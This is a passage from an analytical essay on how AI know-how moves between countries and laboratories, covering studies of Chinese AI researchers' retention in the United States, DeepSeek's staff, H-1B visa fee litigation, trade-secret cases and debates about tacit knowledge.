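If publications do not pass on know-how, a country gains know-how when it admits an experienced researcher. When she leaves, the colleagues she taught keep what they learned, so the country mainly loses her future work. For example, He Kaiming and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design for networks with very many layers, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an account of a Washington Post article by the researcher Damien Ma, calls it the most-cited research paper of this century and says that nearly all generative AI models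 use its central idea. Laboratories everywhere could use that idea regardless of where He Kaiming lived. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and works for Google DeepMind, so American institutions also get his later work and teaching.

If a few people contribute far more than the rest, a government should recruit those people and put less effort into training thousands of extra graduates. But it has to recognise them early. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, had only just finished his first degree when he went to the United States for a doctorate in 2015, so no scheme for famous scientists would have picked him. Admitting many promising students may still be the only practical way to get the few who go on to contribute most.

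If compute limits progress, both policies matter less, because extra researchers would be waiting for chips. A government would then gain more by helping its laboratories buy hardware or by keeping hardware from its rivals. If skill belongs mainly to organisations, as the organisational view holds, recruiting people one at a time brings in little of it.

### Who stayed and who never came

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on a sample of 675 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were in China and 3 were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

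The American government gave Chinese AI researchers plenty of reasons to leave. From 2018, officials delayed Chinese students' visas and discussed banning the students altogether. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the government. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called the country's success in keeping these researchers "honestly quite surprising".

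With a sample of only 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 79 to 92 per cent. The follow-up also counts every researcher equally, which is a mistake if the people-driven view is right. Of the ten who went back, two founded companies, two took leading jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Yang was one of the founders, and his company's models now compete with Meta's. The United States kept 87 per cent of the researchers, but its share of their eventual contributions may be higher or lower.

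The follow-up doesn't cover people who never came. The best source on them is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Three years earlier, the shares were 27 per cent in China and 46 per cent in the United States. Among authors with a first degree from China, the share working there rose from 57 to 69 per cent. The share of this group working in the United States fell from 31.8 to 21.2 per cent, according to 세계일보's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a South Korean newspaper report on the same study.

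Although the percentages fell, the number of China-educated authors working in the United States rose from about 460 in the 2022 sample to about 1,250 in the 2025 sample. Ma and Yang traced a larger fraction of authors the second time, but the number still more than doubled after correcting for this. NeurIPS grew even faster, and most of its new Chinese authors stayed in China. The United States still gained a net 2,145 authors from other countries, while China lost a net 1,729.

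Ma and Yang suggest that more people stay in China because its AI industry offers more jobs and because American visas are harder to get, but their data cannot separate the effects of the two. In an interview described in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Ma said that pay in China had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, which would keep some people at home regardless of visa rules.

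### The people who built DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the researchers at a successful Chinese laboratory. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of researchers' publications, citations and institutions, to look up the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, and found institutions for 201 of them. Of those 201, more than half (111) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. About a quarter (49) had been at an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

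In June 2026 the two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. It covers seven papers and 356 authors, 271 of them with known institutions. The share who had only been at Chinese institutions had fallen slightly to 53.5 per cent, and the share with an American link had risen to about 30 per cent. Of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers, only 10 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, a smaller share than among the rest.

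Some of the foreign links are hard to believe. The 2025 paper's list of American institutions that OpenAlex connected to DeepSeek's authors includes Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Texas, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a charity for babies and toddlers. OpenAlex probably merged different people with the same name, since many Chinese names look identical in Latin letters, though a few DeepSeek staff may have had unusual careers. The paper even lists several moves between China and the United States for Liang himself. His remark that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad is also hard to reconcile with a quarter of the authors having American ties.

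Such mistakes add false foreign links, so the true share of home-trained staff could well be higher than the study reports. There is also an error in the other direction, because OpenAlex locates people by their publications and would miss someone who took a master's degree in California but published nothing there.

Zegart and Johnston also draw a conclusion about retention that their sample can't support. They report that most of the authors with American experience went back to China, and describe American universities as stepping stones. But they sampled people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers go to the United States, 90 stay, and the other 10 join a laboratory in Hangzhou. Someone who studies only that laboratory will find that all of its American-trained staff went home. The update's finding that longer stays did not make people more likely to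 remain has the same flaw, and it rests on 13 people.

The studies fit together once it is clear whom each one counted.

| Study | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 China-educated authors at American institutions in 2019 | 87 still at American institutions in 2025 |
| Carnegie Endowment | 5,903 China-educated authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 69% work in China, 21% in the United States |
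| Zegart and Johnston | 201 authors of DeepSeek's first five papers | 55% only ever at Chinese institutions, 24% with an American link |
| Hoover Institution | 271 authors of DeepSeek's first seven papers | 53.5% only ever at Chinese institutions, 30% with an American link |

Most Chinese researchers who went to the United States stayed. A growing share of later Chinese researchers never went there. DeepSeek hired largely from this later group, along with a minority who had been abroad.

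None of this measures very well how many people return. Ma and Yang compare where authors took their first degree with where they work now, so someone who spent ten years in California and then returned to Beijing counts as having stayed in China. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are returning. This is compatible with a high retention rate, because if the number of Chinese researchers in the United States doubles and one in ten still leaves, the number who go home also doubles.

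### What a count of authors misses

All these studies identify skilled people by their publications, but much of the skill that goes into a large model never appears in a paper. Someone who keeps thousands of chips working during a two-month training run, or who spots a bad data source before it spoils the model, may have no papers at NeurIPS. Researchers also publish far less once they move to industry.

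A conference count increasingly measures academic research, so it undercounts the top researchers of any country where they work for secretive companies. In 2022 Google employed more of the traced authors than any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University held the first two places, and Microsoft and Meta had dropped out of the top ten. Google had fallen to seventh, behind six universities, although it had not become worse at AI than they were.

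Students also inflate the numbers. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of an analysis by The Economist, cites figures from the data company Digital Science showing that 47 per cent of China's AI researchers are students, compared with 30 per cent in the West. Some of them will become excellent, but they can't yet do the work of a team that has trained five large models. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and nearly three times as many in 2025, so the typical author is probably less exceptional than before.

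Ma and Yang used a non-random sample of 10,280 authors. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, they depended on authors who keep structured profiles of their education and jobs, a habit that may differ between countries. The baseline for 2022 is also uncertain. Ma and Yang say that the share of US-based authors who were educated in China has risen by 4 percentage points since 2022, and their counts put it at about 36 per cent in 2025. But KrASIA quotes an earlier edition of the study as giving 38 per cent for 2022, which would mean the share fell slightly.

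The Economist found that, of 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5, 15 per cent had a degree from a Chinese institution. By comparison, about 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and management staff. At Meta, a leaked list suggested that half the first members of its new laboratory came from China. Given how much the two companies seem to differ, conference authors may not be representative of the staff at either.

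Citations are no better as a measure. Zegart and Johnston use them to dispute the idea that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced people. They compare its authors with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1, using the h-index, which is 7 for someone with seven papers that have each been cited at least seven times. The median was 7 at DeepSeek and 6 at OpenAI. These figures may show only that the h-index is a poor guide to who can build a reasoning model, since OpenAI built one first with a team whose median was 6. That seems at least as likely as the alternative, that DeepSeek's typical author was as accomplished as OpenAI's. The medians also don't describe researchers alone, because about a quarter of the people credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper labelled data or worked in business and compliance. DeepSeek's median citations doubled between the two studies, but this is weak evidence of ability too,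 since the later study partly attributes the increase to the attention DeepSeek's own models received in 2025.

### Does DeepSeek count against the people-driven view?

The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek showcases China's great strides in nurturing AI talent* took DeepSeek as proof that brains, not machines, will decide the technology contest. The backgrounds of DeepSeek's staff support a narrower conclusion. If AI advances through concentrations of skilled people, a laboratory in Hangzhou that gathers them should do well, wherever they went to university. Its China-trained staff are strong evidence against the belief that one country holds nearly all the skilled people, but the people-driven view never included that belief.

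They fit less well with the view that know-how about large models passes only from person to person. If it did, DeepSeek would have needed people from the laboratories that already had it. The 2025 paper links its authors to 65 American institutions, including Google (for one author) but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. OpenAlex could easily miss an engineer who published nothing while working at one of them. Still, DeepSeek's staff probably learned most of what they knew from papers, open code, their own experiments and each other.

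Some researchers may have learned from foreign experts without going abroad. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing trained Chinese researchers for years, and someone who worked there before joining DeepSeek could appear in the data as never having left Chinese institutions. Citizens of a country with several strong laboratories can apprentice at home.

China's lead in authors has not produced a lead in models. Mint's *A year after the DeepSeek crash*, from early 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese developers take about seven months on average to match a new American release. The most obvious reason, which the article also gives, is the spending gap. The largest AI infrastructure companies, nearly all American, made about $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, while China's internet leaders made about $57 billion. This fits the compute view and Liang's complaint to investors that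 chips were his main constraint. It is weaker evidence against the people-driven view, because the authors Ma and Yang counted may not be the people who build frontier models.

In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Zegart and Johnston argue that restrictions on chip exports and spending on compute are not enough to meet China's challenge. They want the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers and improve its schools. Both could be worth doing, but better schools would take more than a decade to produce their first AI researchers.

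### The $100,000 fee and the student ban

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled foreign employees. An employer sponsors the worker for three years, which can be extended by three more. Congress limits most new visas to 65,000 a year, plus a smaller allocation for people with advanced American degrees. Technology companies use the visa most, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee for certain new applications, mainly those for workers outside the country. A year later he extended it to September 2027.

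Courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. The table gives the position in late October 2026.

| Who sued | Trial court | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The US Chamber of Commerce and a universities' association | December 2025: the fee is lawful | Argued in March 2026, still undecided |
| A group of states | June 2026: the fee is unlawful everywhere | In July the appeals court refused to restore it while the case continues |
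| Employers and workers in California | September 2026: blocked, including the extension | The government appealed in October |

The judge in the first case accepted that the president's power to restrict entry covers the fee, according to the law firm Fragomen. In the second, according to Clark Hill, another law firm, the appeals court thought Congress had not clearly authorised it. The government therefore cannot enforce the payment for now. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that officials have begun approving some applications without the fee, though others remain stuck. National Herald's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* says that a hearing on whether to pause the California case is due in January 2027.

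The fee is trivial for the most sought-after researchers, equal to 0.04% of Meta's reported $250 million offer. But for a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher at $50,000 a year, it doubles the cost of the first two years. The fee therefore does little to stop companies from hiring famous researchers, but a lot to stop universities and small firms from hiring unproven ones. If research taste is rare and hard to recognise early, the fee discourages the wrong hires. It might do less harm if compute is the main limit on progress.

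The fee's effect on AI research would be hard to detect. It was in force for less than nine months before a court struck it down, and it applied mainly to workers abroad, whereas many foreign researchers join American companies after studying in the United States. Most researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 had chosen where to study long before the fee existed.

An older rule probably matters more to Chinese students. In June 2020 Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of merging civilian and military technology. The rule also came before the 2022 count of authors, so it could explain the later change only if its effect was delayed. It may have been, since a student turned away in 2021 might publish a first important paper in 2025, from China instead of the United States.

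Ma wants the government to revoke that order, arguing that America's rapid progress in AI owes a lot to people from China. In a policy brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Simon (2026) makes a similar case for Chinese students, who have staffed laboratories, taught undergraduates and founded companies. He accepts that theft of intellectual property, illegal technology transfer and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real risks.

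Students refused under the ban continue doing AI research at Chinese universities, and Chinese companies may hire them. China loses the benefit of their American training but keeps them for their entire careers. The 87 per cent retention rate suggests that the United States would usually have done better to admit them, provided that today's students would stay as often as those of 2019 did. This calculation leaves out the risk that a rare student takes something really valuable home, and the retention rate is no guide to how much weight that risk deserves.

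### Recruiting abroad and stopping people from leaving

European governments saw American restrictions and research cuts as a chance to recruit. In May 2025 the European Union announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers, under the slogan "Choose Europe". Britain followed in June with a £54 million fund to bring over 60 to 80 researchers, or £675,000 to £900,000 each. Neither scheme was only for AI. Funding a few people generously, as Britain did, makes sense if a few people matter most, but the whole fund is less than a third of Meta's single offer.

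The schemes started from a low base. Britain accounted for 3 per cent of the authors Ma and Yang traced, and the rest of Europe for about 7 per cent. Europe kept only 60 per cent of the people who took their first degrees there, while the United States kept 89 per cent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* notes that no British university is among the ten that educated the most NeurIPS authors. The 2025 data are too early to show whether the new money helped. Researchers also want computing power, so a country that pays for a professor to move but not for the chips she needs may lose her within a few years.

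Mass training helps the country that pays for it only if the graduates can find good work there. India trains people without giving them a reason to stay, and only about a tenth of the 411 traced authors with first degrees from India work there. In South Korea the share is 77 per cent, and one of its universities, KAIST, now ranks third in the world by number of authors. China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States, and its companies now have jobs for the best of those graduates.

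However, China attracts very few foreigners. Only 118 of the 4,174 traced authors who work there earned their first degree elsewhere. In October 2025 the country introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign graduates in science and technology apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. The visa doesn't make it easier to work in Chinese, and a foreign researcher would still have less computing power at a Chinese laboratory than at a leading American one.

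The Chinese government has also made it harder to leave the country. InfoCom reports rules that let officials bar citizens from going abroad for months or years if the citizens' export-control violations threaten China's industrial or technological security. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The number of people affected by these measures is unclear.

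Such limits follow fairly directly from the belief that people take know-how with them when they move. They also make it less attractive for Chinese researchers abroad to return, and China needs some of them back. Someone with a good job in California who is thinking about returning to Beijing now has to consider whether she will be able to leave again, even for a conference.

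## Keeping know-how in and the spread of capability, 2023 to 2026

Companies worry about losing researchers for much the same reason that China restricts their travel. But know-how also leaves a laboratory through papers, conversations, stolen files and copied models, and blocking one of these routes may do nothing about the others.

### How knowledge leaves a laboratory

Publications leave out tacit knowledge because they contain only what their authors put into words. Companies have also become less willing to publish the knowledge that can be written down. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) is a conversation with Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, who host a podcast on AI engineering. Wang complained that outsiders did not even know how large GPT-4 was. He said Anthropic published a lot of research on interpreting models but nothing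 on Claude.

Wang says ideas got out anyway, mostly because people who had studied or worked together talked at San Francisco parties. Conversation is a good way to pass on an idea that fits into a few sentences, but a poor way to pass on research taste. Listeners can also ask for details missing from a paper, as some of Collins's laser builders did by telephone.

When a researcher changes jobs, she takes her tacit knowledge with her, but the new employer may not be able to use all of it. Fanelli said that training a large model takes experts in algorithms, systems and hardware, so someone with an original idea may need the other experts to make it work. The founders of the French company Mistral had worked on Meta's LLaMA models, and Fanelli thought their model was better than LLaMA for its size. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but at the time of the conversation he rated Claude only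 about level with GPT-3.5, when OpenAI already had GPT-4. Anthropic has since caught up. Researchers who leave know only what their employer had learned by the time they left.

Thieves can take documents without hiring anyone. According to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and extracted information on how the company develops its technology. Such messages may include failed experiments and other details left out of papers, but they can't include what staff can't put into words. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on computer chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads.

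Lohn adds that companies are now recording more of this experience so that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can use it. Hackers can copy these records, so the share of know-how open to theft may be growing, though some know-how will remain tacit.

### Using a model and making the next one

The remaining route is the model itself. Toner told the senators that a leading model's weights, or trained parameters, probably fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone who copies the file gets the model's abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Copying the weights doesn't reveal how the makers chose their data or what they tried first, but someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need to know this.

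Running a stolen model still takes some skill and hardware. Wang pointed out that a thief needs code that matches the weights and cannot always reconstruct it. Fanelli used rumoured details of GPT-4 to calculate that one copy would fill the memory of 43 Nvidia H100 chips. Many companies could afford 43 chips, but serving the public takes far more. He guessed that a thief could find enough chips to serve 30,000 to 50,000 customers, but would soon fall behind again because the theft would not include the process that made the model.

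A stolen or released model spreads the ability to use AI much more widely than the ability to advance it. Copied weights help researchers somewhat, because they can study the network, train it further or use it for distillation. But making the next model still takes people who can choose data, design experiments and rescue a failing training run.

### Are the secrets short?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, that laboratories should protect their "algorithmic secrets", meaning unpublished technical breakthroughs, years before they gave model weights the same protection. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the training methods would not help China much. But laboratories were already developing the methods behind far more powerful models, and a stolen method could improve every later training run. He expected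 weights to become critical once models could do AI research, because anyone who stole them would then gain automated researchers.

He also estimated what the secrets were worth. Better algorithms, he wrote, raised compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times. American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their methods to themselves, and he thought this could easily be worth 10 to 100 times the compute. By comparison, he put the effect of American chip export controls at perhaps a threefold increase in Chinese laboratories' computing costs. His reasoning amounts to

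value of a lead, as a multiple of compute = (yearly gain in efficiency)^(years of lead)

The table applies this formula to his rate and to the tenfold yearly gain that Epoch AI's reviewer took as a central guess.

| Lead over rivals | At 3.2 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 10,000 times |

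Aschenbrenner's figures, at the rate of algorithmic progress he assumes, require a lead of two to four years. OpenAI's o1 is a fair test because he had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough. OpenAI kept its method secret, but its lead over DeepSeek lasted only four months. If the announcement of o1 was DeepSeek's main clue, tighter security would have made little difference.

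By April 2026, Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets leaked, as he had predicted they would within 12 to 24 months. The size of the gap doesn't show whether leaks were the cause, since distillation and independent discovery would also reduce it.

The argument for urgency also depends on how easily the secrets can be passed on. Aschenbrenner wrote that many could be explained in a short conversation, and Toner agrees that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, perhaps only one. If so, any of the thousands of people he believed had access could give one away, and securing documents and chat systems is urgent. But if the valuable part is tacit, stolen files are less useful and a rival's job offers are the greater danger. Aschenbrenner also worried about job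 offers, because friends had told him that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper offering senior jobs.

Many secrets probably have a part that can be stated briefly and a part that is tacit. The main idea behind DeepSeek's R1 fits into one sentence, but a company that had never trained a large model would have gained much less from that sentence than DeepSeek did. Keeping such ideas secret therefore matters most against the strongest rivals, who are also the most likely to discover the ideas on their own.

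Aschenbrenner thought laboratories could protect their secrets because probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. He cited trading firms, whose employees could give away the firm's advantage in an hour but mostly don't. But unlike a trading firm, which can profit from a method without showing anyone that it works, an AI company shows its rivals that a better model is possible when it sells access to one.

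### Two testimonies on Chinese progress

Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET and a former OpenAI board member, testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at CSET, testified the same month to a commission on economic and security relations with China.

Lohn lists "the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training" among the things China may want to steal, along with weights and chips. Nobody can download tacit knowledge, so acquiring it mostly means getting the people who have it. He says China has used rewards, such as its Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and coercion to bring AI researchers to the country. He also says American policies that repelled foreigners helped China do this.

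But Lohn says China's motives for theft are mixed. He says American companies want the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. If he is right, the know-how needed to train the best model may be worth less to many Chinese companies than Aschenbrenner assumed.

Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to three of these companies. But distillation can't copy a whole model, and she thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind. She told the committee that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress rested solely on theft.

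The two testimonies are compatible. Lohn leaves open how much of China's progress comes from theft, and Toner says public information does not show how much distillation contributes. Both want the United States to keep attracting foreign researchers. Toner favors targeted security over broad "anti-immigrant measures". She wants companies to be able to vet and monitor staff who handle the most sensitive secrets, though state employment laws may discourage this.

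### Secrecy and what it costs

Publishing less is the simplest way to keep methods from spreading. It makes hiring more expensive, since researchers seem to accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish, and it stops outsiders from finding mistakes like those Engstrom's team found with PPO. It can also leave governments uninformed. Toner warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and pointed out that this information overlaps very little with the secrets of building a model.

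Aschenbrenner also wanted laboratories to separate their teams so that each person would know less. This does more harm if the people-driven view is right, because separating teams to stop spies also stops colleagues from learning from each other. Strict separation is also hard to combine with Lambert's advice to keep the core team in one room.

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has used noncompete clauses to keep some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Some senior researchers must spend a full year on paid leave, which a former employee called "forever in AI". Many secrets go out of date within a year, but a researcher's skill probably lasts longer. The rival therefore still gets most of that skill in the end, though nobody gets the researcher's work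 during the leave.

These contracts have not stopped people from leaving. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data company Zeki cited by Fortune (2026). Of those who left in the past year, 60 per cent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The figures don't show how many had to wait first, or how many would have left without the clauses. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some British contracts also banned staff from ever criticising the company, and that employees feared this could silence warnings about AI risks. Google has told staff it will not enforce that ban against people who leave.

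Employers in California generally cannot enforce non-compete clauses, so they have to rely on trade-secret law. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI for trade-secret theft, alleging that eight employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI (Qazinform, *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). A month earlier, xAI had sued one former employee directly (Engadget, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*).

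Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. In June she dismissed an amended version, again finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026)). This time xAI could not refile. Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* reports that she regarded asking a new hire about past work as a "routine" part of hiring, and that xAI has given notice of an appeal. In August xAI was resisting OpenAI's request for more than $1 million in legal fees (Clough's *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid* (2026)).

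Prosecutors had more success against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He avoided detection partly by pasting their contents into a notes program and saving them as PDFs. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, so they were mainly about the machines used for training and less about how to choose data or design a model.

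Ding then founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which the company claimed "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and said it would only need to "replicate and upgrade" it. Ding was offering his own experience as well as the contents of the files. His convictions were for the theft, so they do not show whether he could have built such a platform.

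A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Ding. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

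Ding left a trail of files that prosecutors could use as evidence. A researcher who leaves with only her judgement creates no such trail and usually breaks no law. Wang said that in California, departing staff can't violate intellectual property but can take the knowledge they gained at work. The courts therefore offer employers little protection against losing the knowledge that is most valuable on the people-driven view.

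### The case for open doors

Perhaps employers are better off without that protection. When researchers can move freely, a laboratory loses people but can also hire its rivals' staff. Fortune reported that Anthropic had 22 arrivals for each departure in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Anthropic would have found hiring harder if most of its recruits had been forced to wait a year before joining. Several frontier laboratories have grown up in California, which bans non-compete clauses. The ban may have helped them, but the state also has investors, universities and older technology companies, so its success does not show how much free movement contributed.

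Openness can also help a company recruit. Fanelli thought Meta's freely available LLaMA models greatly improved its reputation, and Wang said they helped it hire. Outside researchers also improve published methods at no cost to the company, although its competitors can use the improvements too.

Aschenbrenner replies that no company wants to slow down by 10 per cent while its competitors continue at full speed, but the country would gain if they all slowed down. He says it is better to keep a lead while moving at 90 per cent speed than to have no lead because rivals steal everything at once. That comparison is too favourable to secrecy if some know-how is tacit, because thieves would not get everything.

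His 10 per cent figure also implies that American laboratories would be set back by about five months over four years. Tighter secrecy would increase their lead only if it delayed foreign rivals by more than that. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after o1, which is too short a delay, though companies may have kept other methods secret for much longer.

### Where know-how limits the spread

Lack of know-how is a barrier for a group that has money and chips and wants to train its own frontier model, but cannot hire anyone who has done so. Nobody has measured how long this barrier lasts. The nuclear programmes suggest that it slows newcomers without stopping them, and newcomers to AI have much better manuals than those programmes had and can copy working code. Experienced laboratories needed only months to follow o1 and AlphaFold 2. The barrier should also shrink as more know-how is written down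 in handbooks and in the records that companies make for their AI agents.

Open-weight release bypasses this barrier because people who download a finished model don't need to know how to train one. The developer also can't take back the copies they download. Fanelli said that adapting a model like LLaMA might cost about $1,000, compared with some $20 million of computing to train it from scratch. If the best open models stay about six months behind, anyone with suitable hardware will be able to download something close to today's frontier in that time.

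How much this matters depends on the user's goal. A company that relies on other people's releases will always be behind, and if those releases stop, it will have to find its own researchers. But someone who wants to break into computer networks may need only one good enough model, and can keep using it as the frontier advances. A shortage of skilled people can therefore delay new competitors at the frontier, but it does very little to stop people from misusing a model they can already download.

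## When AI systems do the research, 2025 to 2026

People can use a downloaded model without knowing how to build one. Not knowing how would matter less if models could do AI research themselves, because a laboratory could then copy research skill as easily as a file and would lose less when people left. Collins, whose laser study showed how much scientists leave unwritten, thinks models still cannot acquire an important part of scientists' skill.

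### Can a model learn what experts don't write down?

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) begins with a paper that Collins once sent to a group of gravitational-wave physicists. The paper, by a physics professor, had clear equations and figures and attacked the standard design of detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, something about the style seemed wrong, and they thought the time for arguments against relativity had passed.

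Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking in small, closed groups of experts. Language models learn from written text and have no access to these conversations, so they should be weakest at the start of a new line of research, when people are discussing it but have written little. The two accept that better design and training improve models. But they think that when a model suddenly solves a kind of problem it used to fail, people have often written down the answer in the meantime.

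In April 2025 researchers tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem on 20 models. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the last box doubles the chance of winning a car. The new version is set after an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching. All ten people whose answers the researchers counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

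The result is striking, but it comes from a weak test. Collins and Thorne discarded four other human replies, including a bare "yes" that agreed with the models. They also predict that models will get the question right once people have discussed it online. Later success on this puzzle therefore couldn't count against their view, and a fair test would need a new puzzle each time.

Collins and Thorne's argument about conversation also fits AI companies less well than physics. Staff at these companies already write some of their conversations down, in internal messages and in records they keep for AI agents, and Collins and Thorne count email between people who know each other as conversation. They accept that a model placed in an expert group might learn from the group's conversations, as Collins did over 45 years among physicists, though it would still lack the broad training that physicists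 get before they specialise.

They make another exception for what they call "hypernormal" science. In such a field everyone agrees on the methods, and progress means solving many set puzzles, limited only by time and resources. They give molecular biology as an example and see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to it. If Koch and Peterson are right that benchmarks gave AI researchers an agreed measure of success, a good deal of AI research may be hypernormal too. Machines could then do much of it, even under Collins's theory.

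The opposing position is that models can acquire unwritten skill from examples and feedback. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises one version, which Budding published in 2025. Budding counts a model as having tacit knowledge if it contains a suitable kind of internal structure that helps cause its answers. This standard is lower than Collins's, since Collins is interested in knowledge that people get by belonging to a community. A model could meet Budding's standard without meeting Collins's, so both could be right.

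Mathematics provides a clearer example of unwritten skill in a machine. Polanyi argued that seeing a good problem takes a hunch that nobody can state. The economist Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way to generate possible solutions and a test for correct ones. He thought that rules people could write down would guide the search. AlphaProof Nexus, a recent system, works roughly as Simon proposed. Its language models propose changes to a proof, and a program checks them. It proved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. But as Chuma and colleagues point out, trained networks guide the strongest of these systems, and nobody can put what the networks have learned into rules. Their paper mainly promotes their own design for computer memory, but this point doesn't depend on that design.

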